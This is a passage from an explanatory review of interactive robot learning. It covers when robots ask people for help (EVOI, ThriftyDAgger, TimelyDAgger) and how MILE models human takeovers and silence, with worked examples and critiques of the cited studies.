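The charger and cloth results cover only the final, precise part of each task. RLT eventually reached 96.7% with the charger, but needed about three times as much practice. With a single limit for all dimensions together, BEE did equally well with the charger but much worse with the snack packet. Using the operator's raw corrections as targets also gave much worse results on the snack task.

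HIL-SERL never succeeded in test trials with the snack packet or the bowl, and the operator had to control the robot for at least 90% of its practice. But HIL-SERL trained its policy from scratch, and Zhao and colleagues explain that a few dozen episodes are far too few for tasks that take up to a minute. The result therefore shows the benefit of starting with a pretrained policy more than any weakness in how HIL-SERL uses corrections.

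BEE's estimates are less reliable where the person has made few corrections. Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to future work. Consistent corrections can also be poor ones. If the mug's owner always lifts the mug too high when she takes over, BEE will treat her height corrections as dependable and hold the robot close to them, even if a lower path would earn more reward.

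## Robots that decide when to ask for help

HG-DAgger, Sirius and RLIF all need someone to watch the robot, because the person decides when to take over. In *robot-gated* learning, the robot's software makes that decision and calls the person only when it predicts that her help will be worthwhile. This is active learning during a task. The robot has to choose when to ask as well as what to ask, and each request interrupts whatever the person was doing.

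### What an answer is worth

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had robots pause and ask a person which of two possible next actions they preferred. The robot first learns action values for many versions of a task, such as driving for people who like different lanes and speeds. During the task, it keeps a probability for each version and updates them all after every answer. It needs no retraining, so an answer can change its next action.

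The robot decides whether to ask by calculating the *expected value of information* (EVOI), which is how much it expects an answer to improve its choice of action:

EVOI = average over answers of (best expected action value after the answer) − best expected action value now

The robot asks the question with the highest expected value of information (EVOI), but only if that value exceeds a threshold c, which represents the burden of interrupting. Suppose the mug robot reaches the laptop and considers its owner equally likely to be careful or hurried.

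| Action | Value if she is careful | Value if she is hurried | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the laptop | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass close to it | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the robot doesn't ask, it goes round, which has an expected value of 2. With β = 1, a careful owner would answer "go round" with probability 0.95 and a hurried one with probability 0.27. If she answers "go round", the robot does so, with an expected value of 2.56. If she answers "pass close", it passes close, with an expected value of 1.88. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 2.29, so her answer raises the expected value by 0.29. The robot therefore asks if c is 0.2 and goes round without asking if c is 0.4.

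An informative answer can still be worthless. If a hurried owner valued both actions at 1, her answer would provide 0.21 bits about which kind of owner she is, but the robot would go round whatever she said. (The printed formula picks the best action separately for each version of the task before averaging, which makes every question worth exactly zero. The example follows the paper's verbal definition.)

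Myers and colleagues tested the EVOI rule online with 22 people, who stated their preferred lane and speed and then answered questions from a simulated car on a busy motorway. With this rule, the car's average speed differed from the preferred speed by 7.9%, compared with 14.7% when the car asked whenever it was uncertain about the value of its best action. The car asked an average of 8.2 questions under the EVOI rule, with no repeats, and 10.3 under the uncertainty rule, of which 8.5 repeated the question from the step before. Participants also agreed more strongly that the car asked at important moments when it used the EVOI rule.

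The method assumes that people answer immediately, which is difficult in city traffic. It also requires them to compare single actions, which is harder when the actions are sets of motor commands for a robot arm than when they are choices like "slow down" and "change lane". When the researchers ran the method on a physical Fetch arm, a program answered the questions instead of a person.

### The price of an interruption

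Myers and colleagues chose c to produce roughly the number of questions they wanted, so c does not measure how much a question burdens anyone. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) give a simulated robot that has just failed a penalty of 1 for the right repair, 11 for a wrong one and 3 for asking a question. The simulated person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% and a wrong one 5%. A robot that diagnoses its failures correctly 40% of the time has an expected penalty of 7.0 if it acts alone and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the expected penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act alone. They are equal at 59% accuracy.

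This calculation works only with a reliable estimate of the robot's accuracy. In tests of six vision-language models, the models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right, and they did not ask less often when the penalty for asking increased. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy.

The burden of a question also depends on the person and the moment. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) models how much work questions cause for people whom a robot is feeding. The model was trained on answers from 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists simulating such limitations and 89 people without them. The robot then adjusted its questions to the higher workload that people with mobility limitations reported. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*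 (2025), the penalty for asking is highest just after a question and then falls steadily, which discourages the robot from asking several in a row. A useful question can also come inconveniently late. One participant in *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots, had already moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about an earlier one.

### ThriftyDAgger: two triggers and a budget

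A robot can also ask the person to take over. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have it do so when either of two scores is too high:

- *Novelty* measures how unfamiliar the state is. Five policies, each trained on a different random sample of the human data, propose an action, and novelty is the variance among their proposals.
- *Risk* measures how likely the robot is to fail. A network estimates the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay, and risk is one minus that estimate.

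The robot needs both scores because a familiar state can still be difficult. Every demonstration of placing a ring over a cylinder includes aligning the two, but a small alignment error can ruin the attempt. On a simulated version of this task, the trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, but in only 49 when the researchers removed either trigger.

The person sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which she is willing to receive a request. The software sets one threshold for novelty and one for risk, placing each so that a share α of the robot's past states lies above it. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 past states, the 100 most novel states exceed the novelty threshold and the 100 riskiest exceed the risk threshold. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

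ThriftyDAgger's budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the operator then controls it. The operator keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the operator's and the risk is below the median for the robot's past states. In 10,000 training steps, the operator intervened 84 times with ThriftyDAgger and 124 times with HG-DAgger, but controlled the robot for 4,153 steps with ThriftyDAgger and 1,705 with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's policy did better than HG-DAgger's, which succeeded in 57 of 100 trials, but some of that advantage may come from having more than twice as much new human data.

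Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the operator as the number of switches times the sum of the time lost per switch and the length of an intervention. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden here only if each switch took up at least as much of the operator's time as about 61 actions. However, the measure doesn't include the time HG-DAgger's operator spent watching.

In a study where ten people, some with no knowledge of robotics or AI, each supervised three simulated robots, having the robots call for help worked much better than having people watch them. With ThriftyDAgger, people played a memory game until a chime called them to a robot, while with HG-DAgger they had no game and watched all three robots continuously. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. People also spent less time at the controls with ThriftyDAgger (365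 seconds, compared with 533) and reported less mental effort and frustration. The study did not test whether this advantage holds with a single robot, which is much easier to watch.

Requests for help can also interrupt a robot that is doing well. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) found that ThriftyDAgger often did this on a physical arm. Its own robot asks for help when its estimated progress, judged from video much as in ReWiND, drops sharply or stops rising. After two rounds of corrections, average success on four tasks rose from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger. The researchers acknowledge that their method asks only after signs of failure appear, so a robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before asking.

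### TimelyDAgger: asking neither too early nor too late

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of a request for help as a choice about which training data to collect. After each request, an expert finishes the attempt, and her actions become training data. Suppose the mug robot makes a 100-step trip and needs to learn only steps 61 to 80, where it passes the laptop, and the expert can provide 600 actions in total.

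| Takeover at step | Expert actions per trip | Trips | Actions in steps 61–80 | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 120 | 20% |
| 61 | 40 | 15 | 300 | 50% |
| 71 | 30 | 20 | 200 | 33% |

If the robot asks for help too early, the expert mostly demonstrates steps it already performs well. If it asks too late, the data contain no example of how to begin the difficult part, and the expert may first have to undo a mistake.

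TimelyDAgger determines when a robot should ask for help by monitoring features inside a vision-language-action model. One part of the model interprets the images and the instruction, then passes these features, a long list of numbers, to another part that generates the movements. Zhao and colleagues monitor the features because a change in the camera image does not always mean that the robot needs help, while inconsistent actions may appear only after it has made a mistake.

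Their monitor, *Bridge-PCA*, uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the features vary across the demonstrations. These directions define a flat surface through the average, and the score for a new state is its distance from that surface:

score = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖

Here z is the current list of features, μ is the average, I is the identity matrix and P projects onto the surface. Suppose there are three features with an average of zero, and the demonstrations vary only in the first two, so only the third affects the score. A state at (4, −2, 0.3) scores 0.3 and one at (1, 1, 2.5) scores 2.5, although the first is farther from the average. With a threshold of 1, the robot asks for help only in the second state. The software sets the initial threshold so that few successful attempts would have exceeded it. The monitor cannot detect an unfamiliar state whose features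 lie on the surface.

After each takeover, the software compares the expert's first few actions with what the robot had just done and with what its policy would have done next:

- If she begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the threshold falls.
- If she reverses nothing and the policy would have acted almost as she did, the request probably came too early, so the threshold rises.
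- Otherwise, the threshold stays the same.

Each change multiplies the threshold by exp(−β) or exp(β), where β sets the size of the adjustment. With β = 0.1, a threshold of 1 becomes 0.90 after a late request and 1.11 after an early one. If the robot fails without asking, the threshold does not change, so a monitor that misses every failure would never become more sensitive.

In one simulated task, Zhao and colleagues fixed the takeover at six different steps and gave every version the same number of expert actions. The robot had to open a drawer and pick up an object that lay at an unfamiliar angle. After retraining, it succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when she had taken over at step 80. ("She" was a program in all the simulations.)

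They then compared complete methods on 11 simulated tasks with objects that were unfamiliar or in new positions. Diff-DAgger, one of the alternatives, asks for help when the policy's own error measure suggests that it is uncertain. With π0.5 as the starting policy, the average success rates were:

| Source of the expert's actions | Success after retraining |
|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | 46% |
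| Takeovers triggered by a failure | 46% |
| Diff-DAgger | 52% |
| TimelyDAgger | 70% |

TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model, including four with other models. The paper labels the failure-triggered takeovers "human-gated", but they began according to a fixed rule. Their low score therefore suggests that late takeovers make poor training data, not that people take over too late.

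TimelyDAgger also did better than human-gated takeovers and complete demonstrations on a physical robot that had to plug a cable into a board in two new positions. This result is less convincing because the paper reports "selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials".

TimelyDAgger's threshold rule may also make errors with real people. If someone pulls a hand back just after taking over, as ROVE's operators did, the rule could count the movement as a correction and cause the robot to start asking for help earlier than necessary.

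### UniIntervene++: letting software provide the help

TimelyDAgger automates the request but still relies on an expert for the correction. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, automate both and keep the person as a safety backstop. While a robot practises a task, a learned scheduler chooses which of three controllers to use:

- the policy that the robot is learning;
- a controller that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path;
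- a program that combines ready-made movements, such as reopening the gripper and trying a grasp again.

The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus a penalty for using either form of assistance. If it always chose assistance, it would have no data showing whether the policy had improved, so it occasionally runs the policy unaided, and for longer as the policy improves. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

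Across five physical tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 89.7% of trials, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL. A person controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, versus 54% for HIL-SERL. But the 0.77% excludes time spent watching, and someone still has to be ready to stop an unsafe movement.

The method also moves some of the human work to the programmers, who write a program of ready-made movements for the robot. When the researchers removed that program, final success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. An owner who wants to teach her robot something new could not easily write a replacement.

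### Who watches, and what silence means

Robot-gating can relieve people of constant watching even when they remain responsible for the robot. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check objects that the robot had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions:

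| Alerts | Area explored | Alerts per session | Workload out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 569 m² | – | 51.5 |
| When the robot stopped or made no progress | 596 m² | 17.0 | 43.8 |
| When a learned policy expected help to be useful | 678 m² | 10.7 | 39.5 |

The learned policy's decisions depended on whether the robot was likely to recover by itself and whether a person's help was likely to work. People explored more with fewer alerts, but they did not trust the robot significantly more or find the alerts more useful.

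Human-gating and robot-gating miss different failures. With human-gating, the person may be looking away or unable to see the problem. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, force sensors revealed why an object had slipped from the gripper in 99% of cases, compared with 55% for the best image classifier. A robot-gated system misses failures that its score does not measure. ThriftyDAgger estimates whether the robot will reach its goal, and TimelyDAgger measures how far it has strayed from familiar states. If a robot carries the mug past the laptop in the usual way, both scores may be too low to trigger a request for help, even if its owner hates the route. EVOI can account for her wishes only if they resemble one of the rewards the robot learned beforehand.

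*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) combines the two approaches by training the robot to predict when a person would intervene. In simulated driving and grid-world tasks, this method needed fewer interventions than human-gated or other robot-gated methods. A person must still show the robot when they would step in, and any failures they overlook will be missing from its training.

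A step without an intervention also means something different in each approach. If a person is watching and does not take over, she may be satisfied, but she may also be distracted or slow to react. Expert Intervention Learning assumes she is satisfied when it treats uninterrupted steps as good enough. If a robot-gated system does not ask for help, that means only that a score stayed below a threshold. The owner may have been in another room, so the software should not learn from those steps as if she had approved them.

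## MILE: a model of when a person intervenes

A person watching a robot may put up with a clumsy movement because taking the controls is a nuisance. She may also take over just before the robot does the right thing because she doesn't trust it. *MILE* (model-based intervention learning) accounts for both in its formula for the probability that she intervenes. The robot can then learn from every step she watched, including those where she did nothing.

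### Her own action and the one she expects

Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that a person decides whether to take over before she sees the robot's next action, since a robot can't show her every motor command and wait for approval. She relies on her *mental model*, which is what she believes the robot will do next. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Someone watching will probably intervene because she expects the robot to hit the jar and break it. If the jar is plastic, she expects the same collision but is less likely to intervene, because hitting a plastic jar would do less harm.

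The formula needs three things in each state s:

- π_h(a | s) is the probability that she would take action a if she were in control.
- π̂(a′ | s) is the probability she gives to the robot taking action a′.
- c is the cost of intervening, which Bıyık describes as physical or cognitive effort.

Suppose she has a particular action a in mind. She compares its action value with the average value of the actions she expects from the robot, and takes over with probability

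Φ( Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) − c )

where Φ is the same function as in the probit model of comparisons. If her action is better than the expected one by exactly c, she takes over half the time. Averaging over the actions she might have in mind gives the overall probability that she intervenes in state s.

### Replacing action values with probabilities

The robot doesn't know the action values Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık remove them by assuming that the person's choices are Boltzmann-rational:

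π_h(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(Q(s, a″)) over all actions a″]

Taking logarithms gives ln π_h(a | s) = Q(s, a) minus a term that is the same for every action in that state. When she compares two actions, this term cancels:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)

The probability that she intervenes becomes

P(intervene | s) = average over a of Φ( average over a′ of [ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)] − c )

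with a drawn from π_h and a′ from π̂. This version contains only the two policies. The robot can learn π_h directly and use it to act, without first learning action values and then searching for the best action.

The substitution assumes that the more consistently she chooses an action, the more she thinks it matters. If she would brake nine times out of ten, the formula rates braking higher than continuing by ln 9, or about 2.2. A driver who always brakes at a certain crossing out of habit would seem to think continuing is very dangerous.

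### At a crossing

Suppose a person supervises a self-driving car that can brake or continue at a crossing. She would brake with probability 0.9. The cost c is 1, and the noise in her decision has a standard deviation of 1.

She expects the car to continue with probability 0.8. If she has braking in mind, her action is better than the expected one by 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76, because there is a 0.2 chance that the car will brake anyway. Subtracting c leaves 0.76, and Φ(0.76) = 0.776. In the one case in ten where she has continuing in mind, the difference is −0.44, and Φ(−1.44) = 0.075. So

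P(intervene) = 0.9 × 0.776 + 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.71

If she instead expects the car to brake with probability 0.8, braking is better than the expected action by only 0.44, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.26. She would still do the same thing herself, but she intervenes much less often because she trusts the car more.

The model also needs the probability of each action she might take after taking over. The paper multiplies π_h(a | s) by the overall probability of intervening, as if the two were independent. But when she expects the car to continue, she is much more likely to take over if she wants to brake, so she would brake in 99% of her takeovers, not the 90% that the printed formula implies.

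### Two networks and two losses

MILE trains two neural networks. The *policy network* starts as a copy of the robot's existing policy and is trained to estimate π_h, what the person would do. The *mental-model network* estimates π̂, what she expects the robot to do. After training, the robot acts using only the policy network.

The *intervention loss* uses every recorded step:

J₁ = −average of [ν ln p + (1 − ν) ln(1 − p)]

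Here ν is 1 if she was in control and 0 if not, and p is the formula's predicted probability of intervention. If p is 0.71, the loss for that step is 0.35 if she intervenes and 1.22 if she doesn't. This loss trains both networks.

The *policy loss* uses only the steps on which she was in control:

J₂ = −average of ln π_h(a_h | s)

where a_h is the action she took. This is behaviour cloning, and it trains only the policy network. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the two losses equal weight. If the robot has a short list of possible actions, as the car does, they use a single loss that treats "no intervention" as one more action.

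With continuous motor commands, neither loss includes the action the robot actually took. If the person did nothing, J₁ adjusts the networks to make her inaction more likely, given what she is assumed to have expected. If her mental model was wrong, the robot may therefore learn that she approved of something she never expected it to do.

### Silence as evidence

Jeon and colleagues argue that what a person chose not to do is also evidence about what she wants. If she switches the robot off, for instance, she has chosen not to correct it. MILE applies this idea to every step where the person could have taken over but did not.

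Suppose the software considers two kinds of supervisor equally likely. One would brake at the crossing with probability 0.9, and the other would continue with probability 0.9. Either way, she expects the car to continue with probability 0.8. By the formula, the first stays silent 29% of the time and the second 74% of the time. If she does nothing, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she would continue from 0.5 to

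0.74 / (0.74 + 0.29) = 0.72

A takeover would have raised the probability that she would brake to 0.73, so in this case her silence is almost as informative as an intervention. (MILE does not calculate probabilities for a list of candidates like this. It adjusts its networks so that the recorded takeovers and silences become more likely.)

How much her silence reveals depends on how hard it is to intervene:

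| Cost c | Takes over if she would brake | Takes over if she would continue | Probability that she would continue, after silence | Probability that she would brake, after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 61% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.52 | 0.95 |

When the cost of intervening is high, almost everyone stays silent, so silence is very weak evidence and a takeover is strong evidence. The earlier methods ignore this cost.

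### When silence misleads

A person who would brake herself may also stay silent because she expects the car to brake. These are the four combinations with c = 1:

| What she would do (probability 0.9) | What she expects of the car (probability 0.8) | Takes over | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Continue | 71% | 29% |
| Brake | Brake | 26% | 74% |
| Continue | Continue | 26% | 74% |
| Continue | Brake | 71% | 29% |

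The second and third rows have identical probabilities, so the timing of her interventions cannot show which one describes her. The software needs other evidence, such as what she does after taking over or which of the robot's attempts she has watched.

Misjudging what a supervisor expects the car to do could be dangerous. Suppose she trusts the car too much. She would brake in its place and expects it to brake, so she does nothing as it drives on. If the software wrongly estimates that she expected the car to continue, it will count her inaction as evidence that she would have continued too. The policy loss can't correct this error, because she never took over and showed what she wanted.

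Bıyık writes that silence counts as feedback when the person is present and able to intervene, but that person may still be distracted. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that the person may also be waiting to see whether the robot recovers.

The intervention loss makes the effect of inattention worse by treating each step as a separate decision. If a robot receives 20 commands a second, a one-second glance at a phone produces 20 silent steps. Treated as 20 independent answers to the question about the crossing, they would raise the odds that she would continue from even to about 100 million to one. In practice, training a network in small steps would not shift the odds that far, but the loss has no term that treats the 20 silences as a single lapse.

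People also use silence in different ways. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, studied this with volunteers, many of them amateur dog trainers, who taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. They could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In the researchers' model, the probability of no response is

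- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after an incorrect one

Here ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges the action, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the chances that she stays silent when she thinks the action was correct or wrong, respectively. Suppose ε is 0.1, and she usually rewards correct actions and ignores wrong ones, with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. She then stays silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of wrong ones, so her silence is a sign of disapproval. If she usually punishes wrong actions and ignores correct ones, the figures are reversed.

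In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified 227 training sessions from these studies. People mainly rewarded correct actions in 125 sessions and usually responded to both correct and incorrect actions in 93. They mainly punished incorrect actions in only six, and rarely responded at all in three. Silence therefore meant approval in very few sessions. A learner that inferred each trainer's strategy reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for one that assumed trainers responded to correct and incorrect actions alike.

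A person supervising a robot usually has no reward button, so her silence is more likely than a dog trainer's to mean approval. But the result is a warning for any system that lets people praise the robot as well as take over, because someone who praises good movements may expect the robot to read her silence as criticism.

Even reliable approval may leave the task unclear. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, by Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), describes a supervisor who steps in only when a lunar lander descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. The paper's remedy keeps the new policy close to the robot's original one, so the original policy helps determine which intervention-free behaviour the robot adopts. MILE's losses have no term that does this, although MILE starts from the original policy and also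 copies the person's actions when she takes over. In the lander example, those actions would teach the robot to slow down but not how to complete the landing.

### Simulated people who follow the formula

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on four simulated tasks: landing a lunar lander, and using the Meta-World robot arm to open a drawer, insert a peg and press a button. In each task, an expert policy trained by reinforcement learning stood in for the person. To give this simulated person a mental model of the robot, they trained another policy to copy 100 attempts by the robot's weak starting policy. The simulated person took over with the probability given by MILE's own formula. They tuned c so that the simulated person controlled less than 30% of the steps.

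They compared MILE with HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression, Sirius and RLIF, all of which use fixed rules to copy, weight or penalise steps. A fifth alternative predicted interventions with an ordinary neural network instead of the formula. Every method started with the same weak policy and collected data until it had the same number of interventions.

After one round of training, on 15 episodes for each arm task and five for the lander, MILE had the best or joint best result on every task. It tied with HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius on the lander, and with RLIF on the peg. The researchers then ran 20 rounds of one episode each for the drawer and the peg. Within ten rounds, MILE's policy succeeded as often as the expert that provided the interventions, and it later did better. The other methods mostly succeeded less often than the expert.

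HG-DAgger, Sirius and the other methods normally have some expert demonstrations to learn from, so the researchers also tested them with up to five on the drawer task. RLIF still did worse than MILE, which had no demonstrations. The imitation methods became competitive with MILE but stopped improving at about the expert's success rate.

These results show that the formula helps a robot learn from people who behave as the formula predicts. As MILE assumes, the simulated person weighed her own action against the one she expected from the robot, based on watching it. A real person might use a different rule, and the simulations did not include anyone who reacted late, lost concentration or consistently misjudged the robot.

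Other researchers have also used simulated people suited to their own methods. For RLIF, Luo and colleagues simulated experts who took over with a fixed probability, such as 0.95, if their own action was better than the robot's by a certain margin. Researchers would have to test MILE and RLIF with the same range of simulated people, or with real people, to find out which works better with an unfamiliar kind of supervisor.

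### Twelve attempts with a real peg

Korkmaz and Bıyık next tested MILE on a WidowX robot arm, which had to push an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The hole was only slightly larger than the block. The robot started each attempt with the block in its gripper and used webcam images and the position of its hand. One person supervised it and could take over at any time with a PlayStation 3 controller.

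The starting policy could not complete the task. In each round, Korkmaz and Bıyık collected three attempts with interventions and retrained the policy. They report that the robot succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds, or 12 attempts. HG-DAgger and the other imitation methods made little progress in six rounds with the same starting policy and controls. The researchers left out RLIF because it had done worse in simulation.

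Twelve attempts is very few for such a precise task, but the robot's starting policy came from 120 demonstrations that people had recorded with a virtual-reality headset. The paper's statement that MILE needs no expert demonstrations is true only of the later stage, when the robot learns from interventions. Someone still has to provide a policy good enough for a few corrections to improve, such as one the manufacturer trained before selling the robot.

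The paper does not describe the supervisor's experience. It shows that MILE worked with one person's interventions, but not whether the robot would have learned as quickly from a newcomer.

### Ten people and their predicted takeovers

The researchers then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 to supervise the same robot on the same task. They did not report whether the participants had worked with robots before. The participants first practised with the controller. Before each of two experiments, they watched three attempts by the starting policy so they would know what to expect. The software used these attempts to give its mental-model network a starting point.

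In the first experiment, each person supervised five attempts, and then the software retrained the policy once. In the second, it retrained the policy after every two attempts, for five rounds. Participants could intervene whenever they liked and did so about 30 to 40% of the time. They watched and rated the retrained policy after each round.

MILE predicted when people would intervene better than two alternatives. One always predicted that the person would not intervene, which would have been right 60 to 70% of the time at these intervention rates. The other was a neural network trained on interventions from only a few attempts in earlier rounds. The comparison suggests that MILE's formula captures something about how people decide to intervene, especially when data are scarce. It does not show that people weigh their own action against an expected one, because a different formula might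 have predicted their interventions just as well.

Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. They did not rate a robot trained with another method, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred HG-DAgger or RLIF. The ratings are also weak evidence of how often each person's robot got the block into the box.

### Setting the cost of intervening

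The cost c and the standard deviation σ of the noise both affect what the robot learns when the person doesn't intervene, and Korkmaz and Bıyık chose them separately for each task. With σ included, the difference inside Φ becomes (difference in log-probabilities − c) / σ. They explain that they had to adjust both numbers because the scale of the log-probabilities varies greatly from one policy to another.

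Suppose a person expects the robot to do exactly what she would do. The difference in log-probabilities is then close to zero, and she should have little reason to intervene. With the researchers' settings, the formula predicts roughly the following:

| Task | c | σ | Predicted rate of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 3 | 1 | Below 1% |
| Opening a drawer | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Pressing a button | 150 | 200 | 23% |
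| Inserting a peg, simulated arm | 75 | 175 | 33% |
| Inserting a peg, WidowX arm | 70 | 100 | 24% |

In the four tasks with a robot arm, the model predicts that even a satisfied person will be in control for a fifth to a third of the steps. Training the two networks further can hardly lower these rates, because they depend mainly on c / σ. The rates may fit the study's participants, who intervened often, but they would be far too high for an owner who takes over on one step in a hundred.

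The cost values also don't measure effort. A cost of 150 for the button and 3 for the lander does not mean that taking over the arm is 50 times harder. The researchers used one pair of values for the WidowX task, although some people are quicker to intervene than others. An owner's cost may also rise during the day, for example when she is tired or has her hands full. If the software keeps using the old value, it will overestimate how much she approves when she doesn't intervene.

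### One moment at a time

The formula assumes that the person decides afresh in each state. The networks also receive the three previous states, but at 20 commands a second these cover less than a fifth of a second. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may judge the robot over a longer period, for instance by letting it make a recoverable mistake before taking over. They suggest a model that tracks how the person's beliefs about the robot change as she watches.

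The other limitation they name is the assumption that people have an accurate mental model of the robot. Three demonstrations may be enough for a person to learn that a robot often misses a hole, but not to predict what it will do when the block gets stuck at an angle. People's expectations should also change as the robot improves. MILE fits a single mental model to the data from all rounds, so a takeover from the first round, when the person expected the robot to fail, can affect the model of what she expects in the fifth.

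Later work with human data supports the concern about timing. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that people tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled, which cannot be seen from the current state alone. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) found that an adaptation of MILE did worse on 876 real corrections than a model that also learned from how the robot's behaviour changed before each correction.

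## What the corrections of 120 people reveal about timing

Korkmaz and Bıyık used only ten participants to test their formula for when people intervene. Researchers at Yale University have since built a dataset in which 120 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 pick-and-place operations. They have used its 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections to study what the timing of a correction reveals.

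### A robot that only seemed to learn

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to put circles, squares, triangles and rectangles into holes of the same colour. Participants could take hold of the arm and guide it by hand if it seemed to be going wrong. They came from a university community, and the paper does not report whether they had worked with robots before.

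The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful placements would earn them extra money. In fact, the robot followed preset paths, and everyone received the maximum payment. The promised bonus gave people a reason to watch closely, so they may have been more attentive than someone supervising a robot at home. Because the robot never improved, the data also can't show how people's timing changes as a robot learns.

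The researchers varied the robot's competence and the *legibility* of its motion, meaning how easily an observer can tell where it is going. Without help, the competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials and the incompetent one in 25%. Half of the failures involved a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half missed the holes altogether. The motion was of one of three kinds:

- *Predictable* motion took a short, efficient path.
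- *Legible* motion exaggerated its direction so that the goal was clear early on.
- *Illegible* motion first headed towards places where the robot did not plan to go.

The 2025 paper covers about 1,950 corrections from only 60 people, ten for each combination of competence and motion. The later papers cite it as the source of the 120-person dataset, but the findings on competence and legibility come from those 60 people.

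### Higher standards for a better robot

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot more and therefore correct it later. Instead, they corrected it earlier:

| Motion | Robot's success rate without help | Average time before correction | Planned path remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 75% | 13.6 s | 16.1% |
| Legible | 25% | 14.8 s | 4.4% |
| Predictable | 75% | 13.5 s | 14.2% |
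| Predictable | 25% | 14.3 s | 4.6% |

The paper reports no such difference for illegible motion, and found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections than predictable motion.

The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but wait to correct an incompetent one until it is clearly about to fail. MILE's formula has no term for such standards, and it makes a person less likely to intervene when they expect the robot to act well. The study's statistical tests treated all the corrections as independent, although each person gave about 32 on average. That can make a difference between small groups of people look more certain than it is.

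The paper also reports that people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and unnecessarily corrected 2.0% of its successes. For the competent robot, it reports rates of 2.8% and 9.8%. These rates do not match the paper's counts. Thirty people watched the incompetent robot make 1,920 attempts, of which 1,440 were going to fail. At the reported rates, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper lists 1,411.

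The counts do fit if the paper swapped the labels of two measures, the share of failures that people left uncorrected and the share of uncorrected trials that were failures. In that case, people missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, as the researchers had originally predicted. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out each person's first four trials (p = 0.054). People would also have corrected about 6% of each robot's successes.

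The labels affect how a robot should interpret silence. Wang and colleagues advise treating silence as less reliable approval when the robot is competent. But if the labels are swapped, silence was more reliable with the competent robot, because only 2.8% of its uncorrected trials were failures, compared with 11.3% for the incompetent robot.

### Predicting when someone will step in

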